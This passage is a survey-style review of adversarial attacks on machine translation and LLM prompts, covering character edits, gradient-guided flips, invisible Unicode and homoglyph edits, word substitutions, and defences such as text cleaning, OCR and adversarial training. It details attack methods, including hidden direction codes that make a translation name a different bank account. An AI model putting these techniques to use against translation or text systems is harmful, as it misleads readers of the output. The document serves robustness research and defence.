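Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, instead create the missing labels by clustering. They send 50 texts to the target system, convert the texts and the system's outputs into vectors, and cluster the vectors. They then train a small classifier to predict the cluster and attack that classifier, pushing each text towards the most distant cluster. Treating translation as classification with unlimited labels, they report beating earlier attacks by up to 0.64 in relative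 BLEU drop, where 1 means BLEU falls to zero. Pushing a text into a distant cluster may also change its meaning.

### One sentence worked through

The translations in this example are invented, but the chrF scores (β = 2) are the ones they would get. The source is "The doctor arrived late" and the reference is "Der Arzt kam zu spät". The system's translation of the clean sentence matches the reference, so the score starts at 100. With only one sentence, the attacker can skip ranking sentences and start by removing each word in turn.

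| Word removed | Translation | chrF | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | Arzt kam zu spät | 81 | 19 |
| doctor | Sie kamen zu spät ("They came too late") | 33 | 67 |
| arrived | Der Arzt zu spät | 60 | 40 |
| late | Der Arzt kam an ("The doctor arrived") | 58 | 42 |

"Doctor" ranks first, although the system was right to leave the doctor out once the word was deleted from the source. The loss from deleting a word shows how much a classifier's label depends on it, but for a translator it mostly shows how much of the reference the word accounts for, not how easily a typo in it would cause a mistranslation. Trying real edits on every word would be a better test, but it takes about five times as many translations.

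The next step is to alter "doctor". With six letters, the word is too long for TextBugger to insert a space. This example assumes that "nurse" is among its nearest neighbours, which is plausible because the two words appear in similar contexts.

| Edit | Source word | Translation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | docor | Der Docor kam zu spät | 46 |
| Swap | docotr | Der Arzt kam zu spät | 0 |
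| Substitute a character | d0ctor | Der Doktor kam zu spät | 46 |
| Substitute the word | nurse | Die Krankenschwester kam zu spät | 54 |

TextBugger's rule keeps the edit with the largest loss, which is "nurse". The translation of the new sentence is correct, so the attack has found no fault in the translator. The only real mistake is *Docor*, which the system copied without translating, and its loss is the same as that of *Doktor*, a correct German word for a doctor. A 50% threshold on chrF would count the false success but not the real one. The similarity check might reject "nurse", but a threshold of 0.8 does not guarantee this. Leaving out word substitution would solve this problem, and methods that replace words with synonyms or near neighbours need stricter checks.

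The position of the altered words may also matter. The translation company RWS (2021) summarises an academic study in which BLEU fell most when the altered source words were near the start of the sentence. If that holds generally, an attacker could roughly rank words by position alone, without extra queries.

### Losing the "unknown" word

Li and colleagues explain that TextBugger's character edits work because a classifier with a fixed list of words reads *fo0lish* as the "unknown" symbol and so loses the evidence that a review is negative. Of its five edits, TextBugger most often inserted spaces against Amazon's and Microsoft's classifiers and substituted characters against IBM's.

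A subword model still receives pieces of an altered word, which weakens the attack but doesn't stop it. Nematus, the subword model in Belinkov and Bisk's tests, lost most of its BLEU score when letters were swapped.

### What happens when people run it on translation

TextBugger has rarely been tested on the source text given to a translator. *PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used seven attacks, including TextBugger, on 13 data sets, but it measured how LLMs cope with errors in their instructions rather than in source text. The paper first appeared as *PromptBench*, which is now the name of a software library.

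Two of the data sets are for translation between English, French and German. One has 100 sentences from IWSLT 2017, mostly from TED talks, and the other has 99 from United Nations documents. Zhu and colleagues edited only the instruction in the prompt, not the source sentences. For each attack, they searched for the edited instruction that reduced performance the most across the whole data set. The table shows the average relative loss of performance, which for translation is the relative loss of BLEU. DeepWordBug edits letters, and TextFooler substitutes synonyms.

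| Attack on the instruction | IWSLT | UN documents | All 13 data sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 8% | 6% | 21% |
| DeepWordBug | 10% | 8% | 17% |
| TextFooler | 27% | 15% | 31% |

TextBugger did less damage on the two translation datasets than on any of the other eleven. The models that Zhu and colleagues attacked directly had BLEU scores between 18 and 34 with clean instructions, so a loss of 6% to 8% is at most about 2 or 3 points. The losses varied so much that their standard deviations were larger than their averages.

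The small loss makes sense, because a damaged instruction only has to convey which task to do, while a typo in the source can remove information that appears nowhere else. Adding three example translations to the prompt cut the average damage from all seven attacks on IWSLT from 18–24% to 8–11%. These results only cover errors in prompts, so they don't show how TextBugger would affect translation if it were applied to the source text.

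GPT-4's results are even less informative. Zhu and colleagues found it too expensive to search for attacks on GPT-4 directly, so they reused the edited instructions they had found for ChatGPT. Averaged over the seven attacks, GPT-4's performance fell 7% on IWSLT and rose 2% on the UN documents. But in their tests, edits found on one model generally had little effect on others, so GPT-4 may look more robust than it was. PromptBench's attack function also accepts a list of words to leave unchanged, and the documentation page *Prompt Attack* uses it to protect the label names in a sentiment task. In a translation prompt, the obvious words to protect would be the names of the languages.

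In *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (2023), Wang, Hu and colleagues used 30 altered English sentences as source text for translation. The sentences came from *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), a benchmark built by running 14 attacks on classification tasks and having people check the results. Some contain misspellings such as *oriignal*, and others contain distracting strings of characters. They wrote Chinese reference translations by hand and then tested five systems. ChatGPT scored 26.27 BLEU and text-davinci-003, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 30.60, while the dedicated translation model OPUS-MT scored 18.11.

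The comparison includes no scores for the clean sentences, so it's impossible to tell how much of the gap comes from robustness and how much from better translation overall. The edits were also designed to fool classifiers, and an edit that flips a classifier's sentiment prediction may be trivial to translate.

A proper test would run the search against the translator itself and compare the result with random edits at the same rate. Neither study did this, and the comparison matters much more for translation than for classification. Li and colleagues' random changes to 10% of the words hardly affected their classifiers. In Pan, Supryadi and Xiong (2023), *Is Robustness Transferable across Languages in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation?*, random character edits to 10% of the words lowered an English–French translator's score from 43.1 to 28.0 BLEU, a loss of 35%. Random word edits lowered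 it to 31.3. A review's label often depends on a few words, and finding them is most of the attacker's work. A translator has to get almost every word right, so even random typos do damage, and a search can add less to it.

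## Character attacks guided by the translation model

Ebrahimi and colleagues searched for damaging letter edits on the translator itself and compared them with random edits of the same kind, a comparison missing from the TextBugger studies. Their white-box attacker chooses edits using the model's gradients. They tested it on the same type of translator as Belinkov and Bisk's charCNN and on the same task, translating TED talks from French, German and Czech into English.

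### From a gradient to a ranking of edits

The network receives each letter as a list of zeros with a single 1 in the slot for that letter. Flipping a letter, which means replacing it with another, moves the 1 to a different slot. If *t* becomes *x*, the input changes by −1 in the slot for *t* and by +1 in the slot for *x*. To estimate how this affects the model's loss J, which is high when the model gives the reference translation a low probability, multiply each change by the derivative of J for that slot and add the results. Writing g_j(c) for the derivative at position j of a word and letter c, the estimate for a flip is

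J(after) − J(before) ≈ g_j(x) − g_j(t)

One forward pass computes J, and one backward pass computes every g_j(c), including those for letters that don't occur in the sentence. Ranking all the flips then requires only subtraction. Suppose that at the third position of "late" the derivative is −0.3 for *t*, 0.5 for *x* and 0.1 for *d*. Changing *t* to *x* should raise the loss by 0.8 and changing it to *d* by 0.4, so the attacker prefers *x*.

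Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2018) introduced this estimate in *HotFlip*, an attack on text classifiers. The other edits are combinations of flips, because inserting or deleting a letter shifts the letters after it by one place. Ebrahimi's dissertation (2018), which covers the same work, gives the formulas, shown here for "late", where ∅ is the padding symbol that fills the unused places after a word.

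| Edit | Result | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Flip *t* to *x* | laxe | g₃(x) − g₃(t) |
| Swap *a* and *t* | ltae | [g₂(t) − g₂(a)] + [g₃(a) − g₃(t)] |
| Delete *a* | lte | [g₂(t) − g₂(a)] + [g₃(e) − g₃(t)] + [g₄(∅) − g₄(e)] |
| Insert *x* | laxte | [g₃(x) − g₃(t)] + [g₄(t) − g₄(e)] + [g₅(e) − g₅(∅)] |

The estimate is accurate only for very small changes, and replacing a letter is not a small change. The estimate can still be useful if it ranks the edits in roughly the right order. To check this, Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced one letter in every word of the German test sentences, choosing the replacement with the highest estimate each time, and compared the summed estimates with the true increase in loss. The rank correlation was 0.61, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

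This correlation is weaker support than it seems because it compares whole sentences, and both sums probably grow with sentence length. Length alone could therefore produce part of the correlation. An attacker needs to rank the possible edits to a single sentence correctly, which this experiment didn't measure. The dissertation's test on a news classifier is more relevant. One flip fooled the classifier on 59% of texts when the attacker tried every flip and measured the real loss, and on 34% when it used estimates. The estimates often missed the best flip, but the search ran 90 times faster and needed only about one more flip per text on average.

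### Making several edits

An attacker who may change several letters has to combine edits, and the estimates describe the sentence before any of them. Ebrahimi and colleagues use three strategies:

- One-shot: choose the best edit for each word from a single set of gradients and make all the edits at once.
- Greedy: make the single best edit in the sentence, recompute the gradients and repeat.
- Beam search: keep the five most promising edited sentences at each step instead of one, ranking them by the true loss so far plus the estimate for the next edit.

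Beam search is the most thorough of the three and the slowest, but the estimates keep it practical. For a sentence of 80 characters, an alphabet of 60 symbols and 16 edits, it needs about 80 forward and 80 backward passes. Measuring the real loss of every flip with the same beam width would take about 384,000 forward passes.

### Any damage, a missing word, a chosen word

An untargeted attack maximises J(x, y), the loss on the whole translation, and succeeds if it damages the translation in any way. For the other two goals, the loss is computed on a single word instead of y.

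A controlled attack removes a chosen word t from the translation by maximising J(x, y_t), the loss on that word alone. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that people could use it to protect privacy, by making sensitive details harder to translate, or to distort a message, by removing a word like "not" or "joked". In their example, the system translated the name *Auguste* in a German sentence as "Augustine". When the attacker changed *Auguste* to *Afuiguste*, "Augustine" became "Rutgers" and the rest of the translation did not change.

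A targeted attack replaces a word t in the translation with a new word t′ by maximising −J(x, y_t′), which makes t′ as likely as possible. Changing *Psychotherapeut* to *Psy6hothearpeiut* made the system call a man a "psychopath" instead of a "therapist's therapist". Ebrahimi suggests that such precise changes are possible because the decoder learns to match each output word with particular source words, so damage to one source word often changes only one word of the translation.

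To score these attacks, Ebrahimi and colleagues compare the result with a perfect attack. Let T be the original translation, T_adv the translation after the attack, and T_p a copy of T in which a placeholder replaces the chosen word. The attack succeeds if

BLEU(T, T_adv) / BLEU(T, T_p) ≥ α

where α is a threshold that the tester sets. Suppose T is "The doctor arrived late this morning" and the attacker wants to remove "doctor". If the system now writes "The nurse arrived late this morning", the ratio is 1. If it writes "The nurse arrived late this morning again", the ratio is 0.81, which is a success at α = 0.8 and a failure at α = 0.9. For targeted attacks, T_p contains the new word instead of the placeholder. As written, the formula doesn't check that the word has gone. An attack that changed nothing would have a ratio above 1, so the score makes sense only for attacks that have already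 removed the word.

The paper shows success rates as curves over α without listing the numbers. The gradient attacker is well ahead of an attacker who makes random edits in all three languages. The paper does list the effort needed to remove a word, with a limit of 20% of the characters:

| Source language | Edits, gradient attacker | Edits, random attacker | Queries, gradient | Queries, random |
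|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.9 | 7.7 | 2,300 | 8,900 |
| German | 1.9 | 6.5 | 1,900 | 7,800 |
| Czech | 1.5 | 5.3 | 1,200 | 6,100 |

The edit counts cover only the attacks that removed the word. The query counts include failed attacks and look like totals for the roughly 1,100 test sentences. That would be one or two queries per sentence for the gradient attacker and five to eight for the random one. The gradient attacker also has to run backward passes and sort the derivatives, so the two attackers took about the same time.

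Inserting a chosen word into the translation is much harder, because the model has tens of thousands of words to choose from. Ebrahimi and colleagues made the task easier by aiming for the word that the model ranked second at that position. The axes of the dissertation's success-rate plots end at 35% for French, 40% for German and 50% for Czech, so even the gradient attacker failed on about half of the sentences or more. For the word ranked hundredth, the success rate was less than a tenth as high.

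Some of the successes are also less impressive than the "psychopath" example. The model's second choice can be a near-synonym of its first, as when changing *System* to *Sysetm* turned "there's no place in this system" into "there's no place in this scheme". In the example with the hundredth-ranked word, the attacker turned "competition" into "throwaway" by changing *Wettbewerb* to *erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt*, which no reader could decode. The 20% limit applies to the whole sentence, which allows 16 edits here, enough to rewrite a word completely. By the standard of Michel and colleagues, this attack fails because it changes the source's meaning.

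### When random edits do as well

In their untargeted attacks, Ebrahimi and colleagues edited every word once, with edits chosen either using gradients or at random. The table shows the BLEU scores for gradient-based edits before the slash and for random edits after it. Lower scores mean more damage.

| Edit | French | German | Czech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip | 4.27 / 6.98 | 4.50 / 6.87 | 4.31 / 6.09 |
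| Insert | 4.74 / 4.85 | 3.91 / 4.31 | 4.66 / 5.86 |
| Delete | 4.99 / 5.86 | 5.63 / 5.73 | 6.30 / 6.62 |
| Swap | 4.87 / 5.20 | 4.94 / 4.74 | 6.05 / 5.82 |

On clean text, decoded with a slightly more thorough method, the three systems scored 37.54, 31.81 and 26.44. Random flips in German therefore did about 90% as much damage as chosen flips, and random swaps did slightly more damage than chosen swaps in German and Czech.

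The gradient attacker gains most from flips because they offer the most choice. Any letter of the alphabet can replace the original, whereas a six-letter word has only five pairs of neighbouring letters to swap. The gradient attacker's lead over the random attacker also shrinks because one misspelling in every word ruins the translation, whichever misspelling it is, and a score of 5 can hardly fall further. Small errors in its estimates can then put the random attacker ahead.

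Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that because NMT models are so brittle, attackers should be compared by whether they achieve specific goals, not by untargeted attacks. This is sensible, because random edits easily ruin a translation but seldom remove one particular word and leave the rest intact. BLEU also doesn't distinguish harmless mistranslations from dangerous ones. But the table shows only that the untargeted comparison fails when every word is misspelled. An untargeted attacker allowed only a few edits might still gain much from gradients.

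The dissertation describes a lighter attack on translation systems trained on 800,000 sentence pairs from European Parliament proceedings. The attacker changed less than 3% of the characters on average, and 60% of the successful attacks took a single edit. Inserting one letter to produce *RusslaFnd* changed the translation from "Local media blamed Russia for the incident" to "Local media were responsible for the incident". Flipping one letter to produce *Millioden* changed a compensation scheme of 350 million into one of 350 billion. Random edits did far more damage to these systems than to the news classifier, which they fooled on only 2.7% of texts.

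### Training on the chosen edits

The same estimates can produce training data. For each training batch, Ebrahimi and colleagues edited every word with a one-shot attack on the current model, then trained on both the clean and edited sentences. They mixed flips, insertions, deletions and swaps in the proportions found in Belinkov and Bisk's collections of human errors. These four operations account for 64% of the errors in Czech, 80% in German and 70% in French. Training took three times as long as usual. These are the German BLEU scores.

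| Training text | Clean | Human errors | Full scramble | Random edits | Chosen edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 31.81 | 17.24 | 4.20 | 6.78 | 5.50 |
| Random edits | 28.27 | 20.22 | 6.29 | 27.35 | 10.79 |
| Chosen edits | 31.81 | 21.72 | 7.75 | 27.38 | 26.51 |
| Scrambles, key errors and human errors | 29.22 | 29.78 | 28.88 | 10.30 | 6.14 |
| Half chosen edits, half human errors and scrambles | 31.54 | 31.11 | 28.95 | 26.38 | 25.06 |

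Training on chosen edits did not lower the score on clean text, whereas training on random edits lowered it by 3.5 points. The two methods protected the model equally well from random edits. Training on chosen edits also raised the score on human errors by about 4.5 points, a useful gain that still left it far below the 31.11 in the last row. The model in that row was trained on text containing human errors from the same lists as the test errors.

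The scores in the last column aren't fully comparable. For models trained on another kind of noise, the researchers first added that noise to the test text and then attacked the result. The model trained on random edits apparently faced words damaged twice, so its score of 10.79 probably exaggerates its weakness against chosen edits alone. The corresponding French score of 13.60 has the same problem.

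The bigger limitation is that the test used the same one-shot attack and four operations as the training, so the result of 26.51 shows only that the model learned to withstand the attack it was trained on. A beam search is a stronger attack. In the dissertation's experiment with the news classifier, training on chosen flips reduced the success rate of a beam search only from 98% to 69%, which Ebrahimi attributes mainly to the weaker attack used in training. The translation study also didn't run its controlled or targeted attacks on the trained models, although it argues that these are the right way to judge an attacker.

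### Edits that a reader cannot see

*Afuiguste* and *Psy6hothearpeiut* are readable but obviously wrong, and a moderator or a spelling checker could catch them. Other edits leave the text on the screen looking the same. Computers store text as a sequence of numbers defined by the Unicode standard, and different sequences can produce the same picture. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, describe four ways to exploit this:

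| Edit | Stored text | Displayed text | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible character | "father" with a zero-width space after *fat* | father | pieces of a split word and often an "unknown" symbol |
| Look-alike letter (homoglyph) | "paypal" with a Cyrillic *а* | paypal | a rare or unknown token |
| Reordering code | a direction code, then 4321 | 1234 | 4321 |
| Deletion code | an extra letter, then a backspace | the original text | the extra letter as well |

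Languages like Arabic and Hebrew run from right to left, so text that mixes directions needs reordering codes to display correctly. In the paper's example, these codes make an English reader see an instruction to send money to account 1234, while the French translation names account 4321. Google's English–Russian system at the time translated "paypal" correctly as "PayPal", but when the word contained one Cyrillic letter, the system output *папа* ("father").

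Before Boucher and colleagues' paper, spammers and phishers had used hidden characters to get past filters, and *Fall of Giants* (2021) had tested 24 of these characters on commercial text services. *Invisible Threats* (2023) reports that the results included wrong translations from Google Translate. Boucher and colleagues added the other three kinds of edit and a search for the most harmful edits.

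Their attacker sees only the system's output, so there are no gradients to use. The search method, differential evolution, works as follows:

1. Create 32 random candidates. Each is a list of numbers that encodes where to put the hidden edits and which characters to use.
2. Translate each edited sentence and count how many letters one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the clean translation into the new one. More changes mean a better candidate.
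3. For each candidate, build a rival by taking some of its numbers from another candidate and shifting them by a multiple of the difference between two more.
4. Keep the rival if it scores at least as well, and repeat for up to ten rounds.

This attack takes about 350 translations per sentence, and Boucher and colleagues report an average of 432 seconds. To produce a particular translation, the attacker instead minimises the distance between the model's output and that text. To overload a service, the attacker looks for edits that slow translation, and these at least doubled the running time.

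They attacked Facebook's published English–French transformer, using 500 sentences from a WMT test set and up to five hidden edits in each. They also attacked Google Translate and Microsoft's Azure service, with 20 sentences each and only three rounds of search because of the cost. The BLEU scores for these tests, reported only as curves, fall as the number of edits grows. They conclude that one edit can significantly reduce a vulnerable model's performance and that three can break most models. Edits found on Google's system also worked on Microsoft's, and vice versa.

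They give exact scores for one sentence, "And I think about my father", with zero-width characters inserted into it:

| Hidden characters | BLEU | What the French translation means |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | And I think about my father |
| 1 | 19.3 | I think it's the end of the line for my father |
| 2 | 12.4 | I think that worry about my body fat worries him or her |
| 5 | 0.9 | "And" repeated dozens of times, then fragments |

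The cause is visible in the output. The first hidden character splits "about" into *a* and *bout*, and *bout* is French for "end". When the attack makes two edits, one of them splits "father" into *fat* and *her*, and the translation mentions *masse adipeuse* ("fatty mass"). This example is a single short sentence, and BLEU varies widely on short sentences, but the translations are clearly wrong.

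### Why the meaning survives

Michel and colleagues require that the altered source keep its meaning. Someone has to check this for synonyms and misspellings, but an invisible edit meets the requirement almost by definition, because a reader sees the same sentence. In their success score, S = s_src + d_tgt, an invisible edit has a source similarity (s_src) of 1, so any loss of translation quality (d_tgt) counts as a success. The similarity has to be computed on the displayed text, because chrF on the stored text would count the hidden characters as changes. With BLEU as the measure, the single hidden character in the example scores 1 + 0.81 = 1.81, while the best visible edits in their experiments scored about 1.1.

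How closely look-alike letters match depends on the font, and Boucher and colleagues include some that are only similar enough that an average reader would miss the difference. Deletion codes are hard to use in practice because most systems don't copy deleted text to the clipboard, so an attacker has to send the raw text straight to the model. Hardly anyone types a direction code by accident, so these tests are useful for studying deliberate attacks but show very little about robustness to ordinary mistakes.

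The Google and Microsoft results date from 2021, and both services may have changed since. Newer evidence comes from other tasks. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) reports that invisible characters and look-alike letters arrive intact when sent by text message and look the same on Android and iOS phones. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that look-alike letters in exam questions can mislead all modern LLMs. Translation is a different task, but the model processes the damaged text in the same way. The attack is easy to try on a translator because TextAttack includes it as a ready-made recipe and provides lowering BLEU as an attack goal.

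### Cleaning the text first

Unlike a misspelling, a hidden edit can often be undone exactly before the text reaches the model. Boucher and colleagues recommend a different step for each kind of edit. A program can delete any invisible characters on a standard list, carry out the deletion codes, and put the stored letters into the order the screen would show. These steps recover the displayed text with little risk for English, but other languages need more care. Persian spelling uses the zero-width non-joiner inside many common words, so a system translating from Persian can't simply discard it.

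Look-alike letters are the hardest to clean up. NFKC, a form of Unicode normalisation widely used in language processing, merges variants of one character, such as full-width and ordinary Latin letters, but it keeps the Latin *a* and the Cyrillic *а* separate because they belong to different alphabets. It also leaves zero-width spaces in place. A developer therefore needs a separate table of look-alikes, drawn from the 143,859 characters that Unicode had when Boucher and colleagues wrote. Replacing every Cyrillic *а* would corrupt Russian names that are spelled correctly. Replacing a Cyrillic letter in an otherwise Latin word is fairly safe, but an attacker can write a whole word such as "ace" in Cyrillic letters, and then only the rest of the sentence shows that the word should be in Latin letters.

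A more general defence is to draw the text as an image and read it back with optical character recognition (OCR), so that the model receives only what a person would see. Boucher and colleagues tried this on the 500 attacked sentences for each kind of edit. It stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reordering or deletion, and most of those that used look-alikes. But it lowered the BLEU score on clean text by 6.2%, because the OCR program sometimes misread ordinary words. They had tuned the program to the font they used, which probably helped. Salesky and colleagues' translator works directly from the image, but developers have to train it from scratch, whereas OCR works with an existing model.

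## Replacing, deleting and inflecting words

A hidden character leaves the displayed sentence unchanged, but a new word usually changes its meaning, so a different translation doesn't prove that the system made a mistake. In *A Reinforced Generation of Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation*, Zou, Huang and colleagues (2019) point to an earlier attack that turned "playing on the street corner" into "playing frisbee in the park". The German translation changed too, correctly. An unchanged translation can also be wrong. In *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) report that in October 2020 Google Translate gave the same Chinese sentence for "John Biden just win the election" and "John Biden just lost the election". Scoring against the original reference marks down the correct German translation and gives the second Chinese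 translation, in which Biden still wins, the same score as the first.

Changing a word in the source sentence can make its reference translation wrong, and researchers have three ways to deal with this. They can pick replacements that keep the meaning, so that the old reference still applies. They can make a change with a predictable effect on the translation and check that the rest of the translation stays the same. Or they can drop the old reference and judge the new translation against the new source.

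### Changing only the endings

Swapping one form of a word for another, such as "strike" for "struck", keeps the root and most of the meaning. Tan, Joty and colleagues (2020), in *It's Morphin' Time! Combating Linguistic Discrimination with Inflectional Perturbations*, built an attack called Morpheus on this idea. Their motive was partly social. Many second-language and dialect speakers use endings differently from standard English, and a system that breaks on such sentences serves those speakers badly. Morpheus works as follows:

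1. Go through the sentence from left to right, stopping at each noun, verb and adjective.
2. Try every other form that has the same part of speech, usually fewer than five, and keep the one that raises the model's loss the most.
3. Move to the next word with that change in place, and stop if the translation's score reaches zero. If it never does, repeat the search from the end of the sentence.

The attacker needs the model's output probabilities but no gradients. Tan and colleagues ran Morpheus on two English–French systems and compared the resulting BLEU scores with those from a program that inflects every eligible word at random.

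| System | Clean | Random forms | Morpheus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 40.83 | 27.72 | 17.31 |
| Transformer | 43.16 | 30.41 | 20.57 |

The search reduced the transformer's score by 52% (the paper prints 56%, which doesn't match the scores it reports). Random forms did more than half as much damage as chosen ones on both systems. On question answering, where a model only has to find a short answer in a passage, random forms lowered scores by 0.3% to 9%, and Morpheus lowered them by 10% to 31%. Random typos likewise hurt translation models more than classifiers.

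Some of the failures are severe. One English sentence reported that Israeli warplanes "struck" a target in Syria, as an official had confirmed to Fox News. After Morpheus changed "struck" to "strikes" and "Fox" to "Foxes", the French translation was about President Sarkozy travelling to the Democratic Republic of Congo, a mistake no reader of the altered sentence would make. The average scores are harder to interpret because inflections carry meaning. If "student" becomes "students", a correct French translation changes the noun, its article and often the verb, and its BLEU score falls because the reference translation stays the same.

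### Replacing words with near-synonyms

By their own success score, Michel and colleagues' nearest-neighbour attack damaged the source more than the translation, so later methods added a separate check on meaning.

Zou and colleagues use two networks, an attacker that alters the source sentence and a judge that assesses whether the altered source still matches the reference. They train the attacker by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions. The attacker reads the sentence from left to right and decides at each token whether to replace it with a close neighbour from the translator's table of vectors. It gets a small reward at every step while the judge accepts the sentence, and a final reward for the relative drop in BLEU. If the judge rejects the sentence, the attacker gets no further reward. They train the two networks in turns. After training, the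 attacker needs only source sentences, not references.

On Chinese–English translation with a subword transformer, this attack was no better than the gradient attack of Michel and colleagues. It lowered BLEU from 44.06 to 35.48, and the gradient attack lowered it to 35.52. Human raters scored how well the altered sentences kept the meaning, giving this attack 3.79 out of 5 and the gradient attack 3.88, so the typical altered sentence fell slightly short of "essentially equal" (4). On a word-based transformer the two did about equal damage, but the learned attack kept more of the meaning, with a rating of 3.73 against 3.23. Zou and colleagues also tested the random letter noise of Karpukhin and colleagues, which got ratings of only 1.1 to 1.5 on Chinese sources. A Chinese word often has only one or two characters, so losing one can remove most of the word.

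*TransFool* handles meaning inside the optimisation itself. Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2023), in *TransFool*, minimise a sum of three terms:

L = L_adv + 20 · L_sim + 1.8 · L_lm

- L_adv is the average log-probability of the reference translation's tokens, so lowering it makes the right translation less likely.
- L_sim = (1/k) Σ (1 − cos(vᵢ, v′ᵢ)) averages the distance between the old and new token at each of the k positions. An unchanged token contributes zero, so the term favours changing few tokens.
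- L_lm is the average negative log-probability of the altered sentence under a language model, which is high for clumsy sentences.

The vectors v come from a language model instead of the translator. Words with related meanings lie closer together there, and Sadrizadeh and colleagues train a small extra layer that converts the translator's vectors into the language model's. The search then repeats these steps:

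1. Shift the vectors of all tokens a little in the direction that lowers L. The shifted vectors no longer correspond to real tokens.
2. At each position, find the real token whose vector is closest in angle to the shifted one. Most positions return to the original token, and a few land on a neighbour.
3. If the resulting sentence is new, translate it. Stop if its BLEU score is at most 40% of the original score, and give up after 500 rounds.

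Sadrizadeh and colleagues count an attack as successful if BLEU falls by more than half. The table gives the results for Marian, a widely used open system, translating from English to French. Similarity is the same Universal Sentence Encoder score that TextBugger uses. Seq2Sick was designed to put chosen words into the output, and the researchers adapted it for untargeted attacks.

| Attack | Success | Similarity to the source | Tokens changed |
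|---|---|---|---|
| TransFool | 69% | 0.85 | 14% |
| Nearest neighbours | 37% | 0.82 | 19% |
| Seq2Sick | 27% | 0.75 | 14% |

TransFool succeeded about as often (68%) when it used the translator's own vectors instead of the language model's, but similarity fell to 0.78. The language model's vectors therefore help preserve meaning but contribute almost nothing to the attack's success rate.

A sentence can have a similarity of 0.85 to the original and still state a different fact. The paper's main example is a sentence about drivers in a national experiment, "The most eager is Oregon", in which TransFool replaced "Oregon" with "Quebec". The French translation correctly named Quebec but left out that it was the most eager. The omission is a real error, but the old reference names Oregon, so correctly naming Quebec also lowered the score. Sadrizadeh and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of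 change and argue that a good system should handle a new name, number or tense.

They offer two checks that the damage is real. In the first, raters saw an altered English sentence with either the old reference or the system's translation, and scored the old reference higher. This is strong evidence for the rated sentences, because the system did worse than a translation of a slightly different sentence. But the sample was only 90 sentences, with two raters per survey, and the raters' scores for the references correlated at only 0.40.

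For the second check, they translated the French output back into English with another model and compared it with the English source, using the learned metric BLEURT. The score fell from 0.81 for clean sentences to 0.73 for altered ones. A variant of the attack that targeted BLEURT lowered the score against the old references from 0.73 to 0.32, a drop about five times as large. The comparison is rough, since the attacks differ slightly and translating back can repair mistakes, but it suggests that much of the apparent damage comes from references that no longer fit the source.

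### Translating there and back

Zhang and colleagues make the round trip the definition of success. One of their altered Chinese sentences says that "high-level leadership", not "high and new technologies", promoted development. The system translated the new claim properly, yet its BLEU score against the old reference fell from 39.20 to 2.86. To avoid this, they translate both sentences into the target language with the system under attack and back with a fixed second model. If x̂ is the version of x that comes back, the effect of an attack is

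E(x, x′) = S(x, x̂) − S(x′, x̂′)

where S is BLEU. Each sentence is its own reference, so no human translation is necessary. A system that translates "lost" as "won" also gets caught, because "won" comes back.

Their attack, Word Saliency speedup Local Search (WSLS), replaces 20% of the words:

1. For each word, list the ten closest words in the vectors of a masked language model, a model trained to fill in blanks. A parser removes candidates that would change the grammar.
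2. Try every candidate at every position, make the replacement with the largest E, and repeat until a fifth of the words have changed.
3. Undo one replacement, try others elsewhere, and keep any improvement. Some of the undoing is random, so that the search can escape dead ends.

Step 3 is slow, so the search concentrates on the five positions with the highest saliency. A word's saliency is 1 − P(word | rest of the sentence), where P is the probability that the masked language model gives to the original word when it is blanked out. Words that are hard to guess from context therefore have high saliency. These are the results on a Chinese–English transformer, whose clean sentences scored 62.12 after the round trip. The times come from one of the six test sets.

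| Attack | Fall in round-trip BLEU | Minutes per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Random positions, random neighbours | 34.28 | – |
| Random positions, best neighbours | 42.96 | 0.34 |
| Steps 1 and 2 | 56.97 | 2.87 |
| Full WSLS | 57.51 | 8.23 |

The greedy choice in step 2 causes almost all of the fall in BLEU. Local search lowers BLEU by another half a point but nearly triples the time, and without saliency it would take about 25 minutes per sentence. Replacing random words with random neighbours is enough to produce 60% of the fall. All of these falls are larger than the real loss in translation quality, because replacing one word in five breaks most four-word sequences.

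The back-translator is a weak point in the evaluation. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned it on the same NIST data from which they took the sentences to attack. It scored 82.9 BLEU translating the English references back into Chinese, while the systems under attack scored about 37 and 42 in the other direction. It had probably memorised many of the original sentences, which would make any altered sentence look worse by comparison. For English–German and English–Russian, they fine-tuned only on test sets from earlier years, and WSLS still cut the round-trip score by 92%, so memorisation can't explain the whole drop.

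They then sent the altered Chinese sentences to two commercial services. The scores are for the round trip, in which the service translates into English and the same model translates back.

| Source sentences | Baidu | Bing |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41.81 | 38.15 |
| Random positions, best neighbours | 19.64 | 17.13 |
| Steps 1 and 2 | 16.89 | 14.82 |
| Full WSLS | 17.30 | 14.68 |

Both services lost more than 20 points on sentences the attacker built using another model. Choosing the positions well made a difference of only 2 to 3 points, and local search had no consistent effect. Zhang and colleagues did not test the services on sentences with purely random replacements, so it's unclear how much of the loss the search caused.

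The bigger doubt is that the same back-translator guided the attack and scored the result. If the search found sentences that this model can't reproduce from any English translation, they will count as failures of Baidu and Bing too. A bad round trip doesn't show which of the two translations went wrong, so *Generating Authentic Adversarial Examples beyond Meaning-preserving with Doubly Round-trip Translation* (2022) proposes a doubly round-trip test. One of the published errors is also fairly mild. Baidu translated the chairperson of a "convention" as the president of China's National People's Congress, a wrong but plausible reading because the Chinese words for "convention" are also part of that body's name.

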